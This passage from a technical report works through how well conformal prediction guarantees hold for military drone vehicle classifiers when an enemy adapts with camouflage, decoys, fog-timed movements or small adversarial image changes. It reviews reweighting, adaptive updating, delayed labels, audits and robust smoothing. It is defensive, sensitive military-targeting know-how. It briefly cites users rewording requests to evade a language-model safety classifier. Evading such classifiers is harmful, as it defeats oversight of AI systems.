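The guarantees for label sets, missed vehicles and box margins all assume that calibration and operational images are exchangeable. An enemy who changes vehicles, routes or timing in response to the system breaks that assumption. The device keeps using the same threshold and producing sets with a nominal coverage of 90%, but that coverage is no longer guaranteed for the images it receives.

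### The step in the proof that fails

In the earlier proof, the new image and the 99 calibration images formed a pool of 100, and the new image was equally likely to hold any rank in it. Ten of those ranks lead to a miss. The ranks are no longer equally likely if the enemy has learned which images the classifier handles badly and produces more of them.

Angelopoulos and colleagues derive the chance that each of the 100 images in the pool is the new one when operational images differ from calibration images. Each image z gets a weight Q(z)/P(z), where P(z) is how likely such an image is in calibration and Q(z) is how likely it is in operation. The chance that z is the new image is its weight divided by the sum of all 100 weights. Suppose the ten highest-scoring images each have twice the weight of each of the other 90. The chance of a miss, which happens when the new image is one of those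 ten, is then 20/110, or 18%. With five times the weight, it is 50/140, or 36%.

The rest of the proof still works. An engineer who knew the weights could restore 90% coverage with a weighted threshold, which is the idea behind the reweighting methods in the next section. But the weights have to be finite. If a tank under a new kind of netting could never have appeared in the calibration data, P(z) is zero and no finite weight exists for it.

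### Five kinds of change

| Change | Military example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs change (covariate shift) | The first snow, or netting that breaks up a tank's outline | What each appearance means |
| Label frequencies change (label shift) | Rocket launchers replace most of the tanks in a sector | How each type of vehicle looks |
| Meaning changes | Decoys that look like tanks | The appearance of each image |
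| A class is missing from the list | A new self-propelled gun | The listed vehicles |
| The enemy chooses when and where to appear | Columns that move only in fog | The vehicles, and the classifier's error rate in each condition |

*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) describes covariate shift as a change in the inputs that leaves the distribution of labels for any given input unchanged. Snow fits this description if a tank-shaped object in a snowy image is still a tank. Camouflage fits it only in part. A canvas cover that makes a tank look like a truck also changes the distribution of labels for truck-like images, because more of them now show tanks. A supplier's claim to handle covariate shift therefore doesn't extend to every kind of camouflage.

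The enemy can lower coverage by changing the mix of vehicles it deploys, even if every vehicle looks the same as before. Suppose the prediction sets cover 95% of tanks and trucks but only 70% of rocket launchers, and launchers make up 20% of the calibration images. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90. If the enemy deploys more launchers, so that they make up 60% of the vehicles, coverage falls to 0.80.

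The effect can be much larger. *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures* (Kasa and Taylor, 2023) tested conformal prediction on a collection of plant photographs in which 80% of the species account for 11% of the images. With a ResNet-152 network and the plain softmax score, overall coverage was 89.9%, almost exactly the target. When coverage was calculated separately for each species and then averaged, it was 50.5%, which is roughly what a user would get if all the species became equally common.

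Calibrating each class separately protects against a change in the mix of classes. As Angelopoulos and colleagues note, a method that reaches its target coverage for every class also reaches it for any mix of classes. This guarantee holds only if the vehicles within each class keep the same appearance.

Decoys can break the coverage guarantee by changing how often a given appearance indicates a tank. Suppose 95 of every 100 images with a certain outline and heat pattern show tanks. The enemy then sets out good decoys, and only half of such images show tanks. The network still gives "tank" a probability of 0.95, so the prediction set contains only "tank" and is wrong for half of these images. A distance score cannot flag the decoys if their features match those of real tanks. The user has to discover the error from another sensor or from later confirmation on the ground.

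Prediction sets always miss new equipment that isn't among the classifier's classes, which is why coverage fell to 81% in the earlier calculation when 10% of vehicles were unlisted.

**Chosen times and places.** An enemy who watches the system can exploit its weak spots without altering any vehicle. Suppose coverage is 95% in clear weather and 45% in fog, and 10% of the calibration images are foggy. Average coverage is again 90%. If the enemy learns that drones seldom react in fog and moves only then, coverage falls to 45%. Each foggy image could have come from the calibration set, and only the share of foggy images has changed. A separate threshold for fog would prevent this drop in coverage if the device can recognise fog.

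Real changes often mix these types. *Test-time Recalibration of Conformal Predictors Under Distribution Shift Based on Unlabeled Examples* (2022) argues that neither covariate shift nor small adversarial changes accurately describe how two ordinary collections of photographs differ. The five types are useful for questioning a supplier, but an enemy tactic may not fit any one of them.

### How far coverage can fall

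Suppose the enemy has adapted in 30% of encounters, and the prediction sets contain the true label in only 40% of those. The other 70% of encounters still resemble the calibration data and keep their 90% coverage. Overall coverage is then

0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.75

The user never sees the 40% figure in advance, so a worst-case limit would be helpful. One such limit uses the total variation distance, d, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. "The set contains the true label" is one such event, so its probability cannot differ by more than d between calibration conditions and operations:

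coverage in operation ≥ 1 − α − d

When 30% of encounters come from a new distribution and the rest from the old one, d is at most 0.3, so the bound guarantees coverage of at least 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60.

In this case coverage cannot fall below 0.63, because the unadapted 70% of encounters keep their 90% coverage even if the sets miss every adapted vehicle. The bound is lower because a distance of 0.3 also allows for an enemy who replaces only encounters in which the sets would have contained the true label.

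Barber and colleagues mention this simple bound, which applies when the data are close to some exchangeable dataset. Their main theorem instead uses the average change in the distribution of the whole dataset when the new case is swapped with each calibration case in turn. For independent data with d = 0.3, each swap can change that distribution by up to 2d − d² = 0.51, so the theorem guarantees only about 0.39 coverage here. It gives a stronger guarantee than the simple bound for some data that are far from exchangeable as a whole but in which any two cases are hard to tell apart, as can happen with slow drift.

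Both bounds subtract a fixed amount, which matters most when the target error rate is small. With α = 0.01 and d = 0.05, the permitted miss rate rises from 1% to 6%. A buyer who accepts much larger prediction sets to get 99% coverage could lose most of the benefit to a small amount of adaptation.

A tighter limit is possible because conformal prediction depends only on the nonconformity scores. Barber and colleagues point out that the total variation distance between two score distributions is never larger than the distance between the underlying data distributions, and is often much smaller. For example, a change in the sky above a vehicle may alter every image but hardly affect the scores. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces total variation with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the widest gap between two cumulative curves, which is often smaller still. In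 the example, 90% of calibration scores but only 75% of operational scores lie at or below the threshold, a gap of 0.15. If the curves are no further apart anywhere else, subtracting that gap from 0.90 gives 0.75, the actual coverage.

Nobody can measure any of these distances before the enemy first uses a tactic, because an estimate needs a sample of operational images collected while the tactic is in use. Afterwards, computing the nonconformity scores requires the true labels, which may arrive weeks later or never. Comparing the images directly requires no labels but is very hard with so many pixels. Two collections of photographs normally have no image in common, so a simple count of matching images would put the distance at 1 even if nothing had changed.

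Barber and colleagues state that no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions if a new case bears no resemblance to the earlier data. They leave open whether a user could tell from the available data that coverage is likely to hold.

The calculation is still useful for planning. If a share ε of encounters is adapted and the rest still match the calibration data, coverage is at least (1 − ε)(1 − α). With α = 0.1, a user who needs 80% coverage can tolerate adaptation in up to about 11% of encounters. With ε = 0.3, even α = 0.01 guarantees only 69% coverage. The value of ε is a judgement about the enemy, so an intelligence officer is better placed to estimate it than the engineer.

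### Coverage when nobody is trying to break it

Several civilian studies have measured coverage after ordinary changes in the data. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) includes tests on small photographs, and Lee's *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses supply-chain records from the COVID-19 pandemic.

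| Study | Change | Target | Measured coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barber and colleagues | Electricity transfers over two and a half years | 90% | 85.2% |
| Barber and colleagues | US voting, from eastern counties to the rest | 90% | 74.3% |
| Kasa and Taylor | ImageNet to ImageNetV2 | 99% | 97% |
| *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* | CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | 80% | 66.2% |
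| *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* | CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.2 | 80% | 63.9% |
| Lee | Eight supply-chain tasks, before and after July 2020 | 90% | 12.4% to 99.9% |

As a control, Barber and colleagues shuffled the records from the electricity test into random order, which makes them exchangeable, and coverage returned to 89.9%. The loss of coverage therefore came from the order of the records, not from a poor model.

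ImageNetV2 differs only slightly from ImageNet by design, since its makers followed the original collection process as closely as they could. The miss rate still rose from about 1% to 3%, even though the average set grew from 32 to 51 labels. Kasa and Taylor also found that smaller networks often had lower coverage under shift, which is a concern for embedded devices. On the two newer CIFAR-10 test sets, calibrating on images from the new set brought coverage back to about 80%, but the average set grew from 0.89 labels to 1.35 on one and 1.48 on the other.

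The scoring rule affects whether a shift in the data leads to larger prediction sets or lower coverage. *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?* (2024) found that APS kept its coverage on changed versions of ImageNet by returning much larger sets. RAPS penalizes large sets, which left them less room to grow, and it lost coverage. An operator would notice the larger APS sets, but RAPS sets look more normal while missing the true class more often.

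Lee's study has the widest range of results. Lee trained classifiers on company records from before February 2020, calibrated them on records from February to July 2020 and tested them on later ones. All eight tasks used the same dates and APS method, and Lee repeated each with 50 separately trained models. Average coverage fell by 0.1 to 77.1 percentage points, depending on the task. It ended between 12% and 22% on three tasks and stayed at 99.9% on another.

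Standard tests for a change in the data raised an alarm on all eight tasks, but the strength of the alarm was almost unrelated to the loss of coverage. In the three worst cases, the models made wrong predictions with high confidence, so the prediction sets shrank as coverage collapsed. An operator who treats a small set as a sign of certainty would have trusted these models more as their coverage fell.

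The pandemic may not be the only cause. At least two of the three worst tasks relied heavily on a document number, and later records almost never repeat the earlier numbers. However, when Lee ran the same test on records from 2018 and 2019, the drops were no more than a sixth as large. The models were boosted decision trees working on tables, so the figures do not apply to image networks. Image networks may still have the same weakness, because Shaya's radar classifiers relied on the ground around a vehicle in much the same way.

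### How a choosing enemy differs from drift

Barber and colleagues explain that mild drift may raise or lower coverage, depending on whether the new cases are easier or harder to predict, and that users cannot know which without further assumptions. An enemy tries to lower coverage, so coverage measured under natural drift is likely to be higher than a system will achieve against one.

An enemy can also save a tactic until it matters. Suppose a drone unit has 1,000 encounters in a month, and the enemy uses an adapted tactic in 20 of them. If coverage is 40% in those 20 and 90% in the rest, coverage for the month is 0.98 × 0.90 + 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.89, which a test on 1,000 encounters could not distinguish from 0.90. But if those 20 encounters make up a single assault, coverage during the assault is 40%. The total variation distance is at most 0.02 for the month but could be close to 1 for the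 assault.

An enemy may also change tactics in response to recalibration, and the newest calibration images would then show a tactic already out of use. By contrast, when a company recalibrates after its customers' habits change, the customers do not usually change again because of the recalibration.

*Strategic Conformal Prediction* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2024) deals with people who alter their data because they know about the model, as credit applicants may do. Its method requires the engineer to list the possible alterations in advance. For each calibration case, the engineer calculates the true label's score under every listed alteration and keeps the worst. The engineer then sets the threshold from these worst scores in the usual way.

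For example, a tank's true-label score might be 0.40 in plain view, 0.70 under one type of netting and 0.90 under another, so the engineer records 0.90. If this raises the five-class network's threshold from 0.82 to 0.95, the device keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.05 instead of 0.18. The blurred image from the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.48, 0.39, 0.06, 0.05 and 0.02, then gets four labels instead of two. All the additional scoring happens during calibration, so the device does no extra work.

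The set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α, whichever listed alteration the enemy uses. But the encounters before alteration must still be exchangeable with the calibration cases, so the guarantee doesn't cover a new mix of vehicles or vehicle movements timed to coincide with fog. The method also assumes that the alteration doesn't change the true label.

Csillag and colleagues prove that the extra loss from an alteration not on the list is at most the average total variation distance between it and the closest listed one. That distance is 1 if both alterations are fixed and differ even slightly, which makes the bound useless. They therefore advise building randomness into the listed alterations. For netting, an engineer could vary the folds, position and lighting across the simulated images instead of using one fixed pattern.

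### Evidence from the battlefield

Showing that an enemy adapted to AI recognition requires evidence that links the change to a recognition system, such as a captured order or interviews with the soldiers who made the change. A photograph of a covered vehicle or a decoy is not enough, because armies hid equipment from human observers long before classifiers existed, and the same net can be used against both. A pilot's anecdote that drones stopped finding vehicles under a certain net can suggest what to test, but it does not provide an error rate or separate the classifier's mistakes from the pilot's.

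The way armies now use AI makes that separation difficult. For *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) drew on his service as an army aviation officer and on interviews that included members of Ukraine's armed forces. He describes AI-enabled command systems and semi-autonomous drones as reshaping the fighting in Ukraine and the Middle East, but finds that the drones still need significant pilot involvement. Most US military AI consists of narrow tools that help people process data. When a person stands between the classifier and the decision, a missed target is weak evidence about the classifier unless the system logged the classifier's output.

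Trials can provide the rate that such reports lack. A buyer could run a trial with netting, decoys and reflectors on real vehicles and count how often the prediction sets contain the true label. Ye and colleagues ran a similar test with simulated radar reflectors, but it did not include prediction sets. If the sets contained the true label for 60% of altered vehicles and 90% of unaltered ones, and planners expected 20% of encounters to involve altered vehicles, coverage would be 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.84. That figure would apply only to the tactics in the trial.

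## Updating the guarantee as battlefield data change

An engineer can restore a broken coverage guarantee by recalibrating for the images that the device now receives. The methods differ mainly in the information they require. Reweighting needs only unlabeled current images, but it assumes that a vehicle with a given appearance is still as likely to belong to each class as before. Adaptive methods don't rely on that assumption, but they need the true label of each vehicle soon after the device classifies it.

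### Reweighting the calibration images

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) shows how to correct the threshold when some inputs become more or less common. The weight w_i of calibration image i is the ratio from the previous section, the likelihood of such an image in operation divided by its likelihood in calibration. The image's share is w_i divided by the sum of all the weights, including the new image's.

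The threshold is the smallest score such that the calibration images scoring at or below it have a combined share of at least 1 − α. The new image's share is assigned to an infinite score because its true label is unknown. With equal weights, this is the ordinary conformal threshold.

In the earlier fog example, coverage is 95% in clear weather and 45% in fog. Suppose the calibration set has 900 clear images and 100 foggy ones, but fog now accounts for half of the images. Average coverage then falls from 90% to 70%. To correct for this, each calibration image gets a weight equal to its condition's current share divided by its share of the calibration set, which is 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for clear images and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for foggy ones. These weights raise the threshold, which returns average coverage to 90%.

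The correction makes the threshold less certain, because it now depends heavily on 100 foggy images. A common rule of thumb gives the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

The effective sample size here is 1,000² / 2,778, or 360. The actual coverage of a calibrated device would typically lie between about 87% and 93%, compared with 88% to 92% for 1,000 equally weighted images.

Engineers rarely know the weights, but they can estimate them without labels by training a second classifier to tell calibration inputs from current ones. If this classifier gives an input a probability p of being current, the input's weight is p/(1 − p). Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 noise measurements of aircraft wing sections, each described by five numbers. After an artificial shift, coverage with the ordinary threshold was 82.2% against a target of 90%. Coverage was 90.8% with the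 true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones.

An image has many thousands of pixels instead of five numbers, which makes the weights much harder to estimate. A classifier may separate snowy images from a summer calibration set perfectly, so that p is 1 and the weight is infinite. Even in the wing test, one type of classifier gave a probability of exactly 1 in about 2% of cases, and Tibshirani and colleagues had to cap it at 0.99. The coverage theorem excludes infinite weights, as *KMM-CP* (2026) notes, but a rare image with a large finite weight only gets a larger set of labels. For example, if the calibration weights add up to 1,000 and α is 0.1, a new image with a weight above 111 gets a set containing every label.

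Tibshirani and colleagues point out that when a simple cause explains the change, the weights depend only on that cause, so the engineer can avoid comparing pixels. In the fog example, the engineer needs only the share of foggy frames, from a weather report or a quick count, as long as foggy images look the same as they did during calibration. Angelopoulos and colleagues credit other researchers with a version that weights by label frequency, which would suit a sector where rocket launchers have replaced tanks.

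No weighting by appearance can correct for decoys, because the weights depend only on how often an appearance occurs, not on how often it belongs to a real tank. In the earlier example, decoys cut the share of real tanks among images with a certain outline from 95% to 50%. If they also raise the outline's share of all images from 20% to 40%, the outline images get a weight of 2 and the others 0.75. Most of the outline images had low nonconformity scores, because the network was confident and right, so the extra weight lowers the threshold slightly. The prediction sets become smaller while the decoys bring coverage down to about 73%.

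### Unknown mixes of known conditions

Weather and terrain can change during one flight, before an engineer has time to estimate new weights. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, handle this by training a second classifier to recognise the condition, such as clear weather, fog or snow. For a new image, it gives each condition k a probability λ_k. The threshold is the lowest value q that satisfies

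Σ_k λ_k × m_k(q) / (n_k + 1) ≥ 1 − α

where n_k is the number of calibration images from condition k and m_k(q) is how many of them have scores of at most q. Suppose the condition classifier gives 0.3 to clear weather and 0.7 to fog. At the ordinary threshold, the sum is about 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.45 = 0.60. If a higher threshold covers 99% of clear images and 87% of foggy ones, the sum is 0.906 and the device can use it.

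Wang and colleagues prove three versions of the coverage guarantee. The first requires the condition classifier's probabilities to be exactly right. The second requires them to be right only on average among images that get the same probabilities, but this must hold for every mix of conditions that could occur. The third and least demanding version uses one threshold for a whole batch of images and requires the probabilities to be right only on average over the batch. It suits a drone whose software can update the threshold every few minutes.

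This method can protect against columns that move only in fog, because fog is a known condition that has become more common. It does not cover a new kind of netting until engineers run trials with it and add those images as another condition, and they would have to do the same for the next design. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting calibration images by how similar their features are to the new image's, which requires no list of conditions. They offer no theorem for that version, and they found that images with similar features do not always come from the same condition.

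### Adjusting the threshold after each label

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about how the data change. The device keeps a working error rate α_t, which it uses in place of α to choose the threshold. After each case it learns whether the set missed the true label and updates the rate:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − error)

The error is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. If α = 0.1, γ = 0.005 and the rate starts at 0.1, a miss changes the rate by 0.005 × (0.1 − 1) = −0.0045, to 0.0955. A hit after that raises it by 0.0005, to 0.0960, so nine hits cancel one miss. With 999 calibration scores, the miss moves the threshold from the 900th smallest score to the 905th, so the next set is slightly more likely to contain an extra label.

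If camouflage raises the miss rate to 60%, the working rate falls by an average of 0.0025 per case. It would reach zero after about 40 cases if the miss rate stayed that high, but larger prediction sets would lower the miss rate and slow the fall. When the working rate is below zero, the device returns every label on the list.

That behaviour leads directly to a guarantee. A set with every label cannot miss, so the working rate rises again and never drops below −γ. Above 1, the device returns an empty set, which always misses, so the rate never exceeds 1 + γ. The updates over T cases add up to γ times the difference between αT and the number of misses. Since the rate stays within those limits,

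|average error − α| ≤ (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (Tγ)

With γ = 0.005 and α_1 = 0.1, the gap between the observed and target miss rates is at most about 0.18 after 1,000 labelled cases and 0.018 after 10,000. Gaps this large are possible only when there are too few misses. When there are too many, the same algebra limits the gap to (α_1 + γ)/(Tγ), which is 0.021 after 1,000 cases, or at most 21 more misses than the target allows. The proof uses only the update rule, so these bounds hold even if the enemy observes every prediction set and responds to it.

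The bound holds only if the list of labels is complete. If unlisted self-propelled guns make up 20% of the vehicles, the working rate falls indefinitely, and the device returns every label for every image and still misses the target. The software should either leave confirmed unlisted vehicles out of the update or stop the rate from falling below zero.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks. They show results for four on which a fixed threshold clearly failed, including Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. With adaptive updates, coverage over any 500 trading days stayed within the range expected from chance alone. The method also did well on the other eight stocks. However, the true answer is available every trading day without extra work, which is not the case on a battlefield.

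### Misses that bunch in an assault

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the adaptive guarantee weaker than the usual one because it holds only on average over the data stream. A device that returned every label in 90% of cases and an empty set in the rest would meet a 90% target exactly but give the user no information. A large step size can cause a milder form of this problem. Raising γ to 0.05 shrinks the gap after 1,000 cases from 0.18 to 0.019, but three misses in a row then take the working rate from 0.1 to below zero.

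A slow update has the opposite weakness. A quiet period with 400 easily recognised vehicles and no misses raises the working rate from 0.1 to 0.3, which makes the sets smaller. If difficult vehicles then appear, the device starts with a threshold suited to easy ones. The bound would allow up to 71 misses in the next 100 cases: the usual 10, 40 left over from the quiet period and the original allowance of 21. An enemy who understands the rule could time an assault to follow such a period.

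The engineer can remove the leftover misses by capping the working rate at α. The bound on excess misses then applies to any period, however quiet the weeks before it, so at most about 31 of those 100 cases could be misses. However, the cap also prevents the device from using smaller sets in quiet periods. The bound still assumes that each label arrives before the next case.

A stricter approach caps the number of misses. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) studies rules that keep it at or below αt after every case t. With α = 0.1, no miss is allowed in the first nine cases and at most 100 in the first 1,000. A device can guarantee this only by returning every label whenever another miss would exceed the cap. But unused allowance builds up when misses are rare, so the cap alone does not prevent later misses from occurring close together.

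*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), a follow-up by Gibbs and Candès, lets the step size vary in order to adapt faster. It guarantees a limit on regret over every interval of a chosen length, where regret is how much worse the updates do than the best fixed working rate for that interval. This does not guarantee 90% coverage in each interval. No update can help with the first vehicles that carry a new camouflage, because the device has no labels for them yet. An assault involving 20 encounters may be over before the threshold has moved far.

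A buyer can measure how misses bunch together instead of relying on the average miss rate. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, report the largest gap between the miss rate and its target in any run of 100 or 250 consecutive cases. For a military trial, the run should be as long as a typical engagement. The buyer should allow for chance in short runs, since 100 cases at a true miss rate of 10% commonly produce between 4 and 16 misses.

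### Labels that arrive late, selectively or never

Labels may arrive late, as when an analyst confirms a vehicle's type a week after a drone photographs it. El Halabi and Brandt analyse the case in which every label arrives τ cases late. With τ = 5, the result of case 1 updates the working rate for case 6, the result of case 2 updates the rate for case 7, and so on. The device in effect runs five separate adaptive sequences, each learning from a fifth of the cases. The guarantee still holds, but the bound on the gap is τ times as large. With γ = 0.005 and a delay of 50 cases, the bound is about 0.9 after 10,000 cases, which guarantees almost nothing. The limit on excess misses is more useful. It allows at most 1,050 in 10,000 cases, for a total miss rate of about 20%.

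Running several copies, each with its own quota, extends the hard cap to late labels in the same way. With a delay of 50 cases, there are 51 copies, and none may miss in its first nine cases, so the device would have to return every possible label for each of the first 459 vehicles.

Whether a late label is still useful depends on how long the enemy keeps a tactic. El Halabi and Brandt divide the labeling delay by the time over which past errors still help to predict new ones. In their simulations, this ratio explained the method's performance well when successive errors were correlated in a simple way, but less well for other patterns. If the correlation decays over about three days and labels take two weeks, the ratio is 4.7 and only about 1% of the correlation is left when the labels arrive, so updates would follow a tactic that the enemy has probably abandoned.

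Some labels never arrive, and those that do are rarely a random sample. An army is more likely to identify a vehicle that it has struck or captured, and it mostly strikes vehicles that the classifier identified with confidence. Suppose the prediction sets miss the true class for 5% of the vehicles that somebody later examines and 25% of the rest. The update uses only the examined vehicles, so it shrinks the sets until the miss rate for those vehicles reaches the 10% target, and coverage of the rest falls below 75%. The long-run guarantee holds only for the examined vehicles. Labels can also be wrong, for instance when a crew reports a burnt decoy as a destroyed tank.

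*Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) extends its guarantee to labels that arrive up to D rounds late and discards any that take longer. Two constants in its bounds grow in proportion to D, and its experiments cover only a delay of one round. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) handles systems that cannot track every prediction until its label arrives, so its method also decides which cases to follow and for how long. For an army, tracking a case might mean keeping a second drone over a vehicle. The method also applies to graded losses, such as the share of vehicles that a detector misses.

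Random selection avoids the bias in which vehicles get labels. Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, study a system that either returns a prediction set or asks for the true label, but never learns whether a set it returned was right. This resembles a drone that refers some images to an analyst and acts on the others. The device refers each image with a small fixed probability and uses the answers to score a list of candidate thresholds. For T cases and m candidate thresholds, it refers a share of T^(−1/3), and

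expected coverage ≥ β − (2√(ln m) + 1) / T^(1/3)

where β is a setting between 0 and 1 and every referral counts as a miss. For 10,000 cases, the analyst labels about 464 images. With six thresholds, the subtracted term is 0.17, so even β = 1 guarantees only 83% coverage. The theorem cannot promise 90% for a stream shorter than about 50,000 cases.

Measured coverage was often higher than the theorem guarantees. Skalse and colleagues tested the new method on a classifier that sorts requests to a language model into one safe and 13 risky categories. When users had reworded requests to evade the classifier, its accuracy fell from 78.5% to 59.1%. At similar coverage, adaptive conformal inference gave only modestly smaller sets than the new method, even though it received every label and the new method received only about 5% of them. The number of candidate thresholds had a larger effect. Increasing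 it from 8 to 64 shrank the average set from 5.75 labels to 2.99 but lowered coverage from 77.6% to 72.1%.

The guarantee covers an enemy who knows the classifier, the method and the target, but not one who reacts to the sets during the operation, a case Skalse and colleagues leave open. They also prove that choosing which images to refer, for example the most doubtful ones, cannot give a better worst-case guarantee than choosing at random. An army that refers doubtful images for good operational reasons should therefore add a random sample for calibration.

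Some systems get no usable labels. *ELLIPSE*, a study of stair-climbing robots, rejected online conformal methods because people would have had to mark the correct path by hand, which is costly and prone to error. Instead, it recalibrated once before deployment. This assumes that errors in service are closer in size to errors on held-out data than to training errors, an assumption that an enemy can break at any time.

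### Auditing the classifier on a new batch of labels

If analysts can label a few hundred recent images, the engineer can recalibrate on them. The ordinary guarantee then holds for later images that are exchangeable with the new batch, even if both differ greatly from the original data. It still holds only on average across those images, so most of the misses could be camouflaged vehicles.

To reduce that imbalance, *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) uses part of the batch to train a small audit model that estimates the probability r that the classifier's top label is right. The top label then gets probability r, and the other labels share the rest in proportion to their original probabilities. Suppose the classifier gives tank 0.90, carrier 0.06 and truck 0.04, but the audit model estimates that r is 0.5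 for such images. The new probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The engineer uses these corrected probabilities to set the conformal threshold on the rest of the batch.

Unlike reweighting, the audit can correct for decoys, because recent labels show that a tank-like outline no longer reliably means a tank. The list must include a correct label for the decoy, such as "other". The engineer does not need the original training data or any change to the classifier, so the audit suits a buyer whose classifier has frozen weights.

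Zhou and colleagues tested batches of 200 to 5,000 labelled cases on artificial data and 200 to 2,000 on tissue images from two hospitals. In the tissue test, 10% of the images came from a hospital that was not in the classifier's training data. Ordinary conformal prediction, calibrated on the same labels, also reached 90% average coverage, but its coverage fell well below that on the images the classifier found hardest. The audited versions covered those images better without enlarging the prediction sets for easy images. Retraining the classifier on the batch instead produced unnecessarily large sets.

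With 200 labels, the small end of that range, training the audit model on half of them leaves only 100 to set the threshold. The actual coverage of one device then has the range calculated earlier, 84% to 95%. A second version of the method also guarantees coverage separately for images that the classifier handles well and images that it handles badly, but this guarantee weakens with each image that the audit model puts in the wrong group. If hard images make up 20% of the total and the audit model misplaces 5% of all images, the guaranteed coverage of the hard group falls from 90% to 62.5%. Zhou and colleagues say the main limitation is that the method depends on the audit model. They leave continuous updating to future work, so for now a new enemy tactic requires a new batch of labels.

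| Method | Labels needed after deployment | Main condition | What the theorem promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted threshold (Tibshirani and colleagues) | None | Known weights; each appearance keeps its meaning | Average coverage |
| Mix of known conditions (Wang and colleagues) | None | No new conditions; accurate condition classifier | Average coverage in the current mix |
| Weights from similar features (Wang and colleagues) | None | Similar features mean similar conditions | No theorem |
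| Adaptive updates (Gibbs and Candès) | Every case, before the next | Complete list of labels | Long-run coverage |
| Delayed updates (El Halabi and Brandt) | Every case, τ cases late | Complete list of labels | Long-run coverage, with a gap up to τ times as large |
| Random referrals (Skalse and colleagues) | About 5% of 10,000 cases | Enemy does not react to the sets | Expected coverage, less a term that shrinks slowly |
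| Audited prediction (Zhou and colleagues) | One recent batch; tests used 200 or more | Later images resemble the batch | Average coverage |

### Running cost and memory

All of these methods need far less computation than one forward pass. Adaptive conformal inference tracks one number, updates it with one multiplication and two additions, and looks up a threshold in a sorted list. A thousand calibration scores take 4 KB at 32 bits each. El Halabi and Brandt kept only the latest 250 or 500 scores, which take 1 to 2 KB and fit even on the microcontroller with 64 KB of working memory. The weighted threshold needs another 4 KB for the weights and about a thousand additions per image. Random referral stores one number for each candidate threshold.

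The audit model and the condition classifier need more computation, but they can reuse features the main network has already computed. With 512 features, a simple linear audit model needs about 512 multiplications per image. Audited prediction with several overlapping groups requires solving an optimisation problem for each label, so the version with two groups and two stored thresholds suits a small device better.

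Late labels increase memory use the most, because the device has to keep each prediction until its label arrives. For five classes, the probabilities, threshold and identifier take about 32 bytes per prediction. A thousand waiting predictions would use half of the microcontroller's working memory, but a negligible share of the 8 GB on a Jetson module. The device can avoid this by sending the records to a ground station, which computes the updates and returns a new 4-byte threshold before the next flight. The ground station can also pool labels from several drones, so a miss by one drone raises the threshold for all. Pooling works best if the drones use the same compiled network and camera.

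## Guarantees against small deliberate changes to the input

The updating methods react to a tactic after the enemy has used it. Robust conformal prediction prepares for deliberate changes in advance, provided that they are small. If the enemy turns an image x into x + δ, the promise is

P(the set for x + δ contains the true label) ≥ 1 − α, for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r

The perturbation radius r is the largest change that the guarantee covers. Most methods scale pixel values to run from 0 to 1 and measure a change as the square root of the sum of the squared differences in those values. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). With r = 0.25, the guarantee covers an enemy shifting every value by 0.0045, about one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255, or shifting a single value by a quarter of its range.

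The guarantee holds even if the enemy knows the network and chooses the worst δ for each image. The unaltered image must still be exchangeable with the calibration images, so the guarantee does not extend to the first snow or a new type of vehicle.

Ordinary prediction sets can fail under small deliberate changes to the input. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) reports that attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier reduced coverage almost to zero at very small radii. Coverage fell much more slowly when random noise was added to the images before classification. Most methods for making prediction sets robust build on that effect.

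### How added noise limits the effect of a change

Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Suppose "tank" passes the conformal threshold in 90% of the noisy copies of an image, and the enemy's change shifts all the noisy copies by at most r. In the worst case, all the failing copies lie beyond a flat boundary 1.28 standard deviations from the centre of the distribution, and the change shifts the distribution straight towards that boundary. With σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, the shift is half a standard deviation. This leaves the boundary 0.78 standard deviations from the centre, so 78% of the copies still pass.

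For any starting pass rate β,

pass rate after the change ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) − r/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z standard deviations. The bound assumes the worst possible arrangement of failing copies, so it holds for any network. It also holds if the device rounds the noisy image to INT8, as long as the software adds the noise first.

### From 10,000 forward passes to 150

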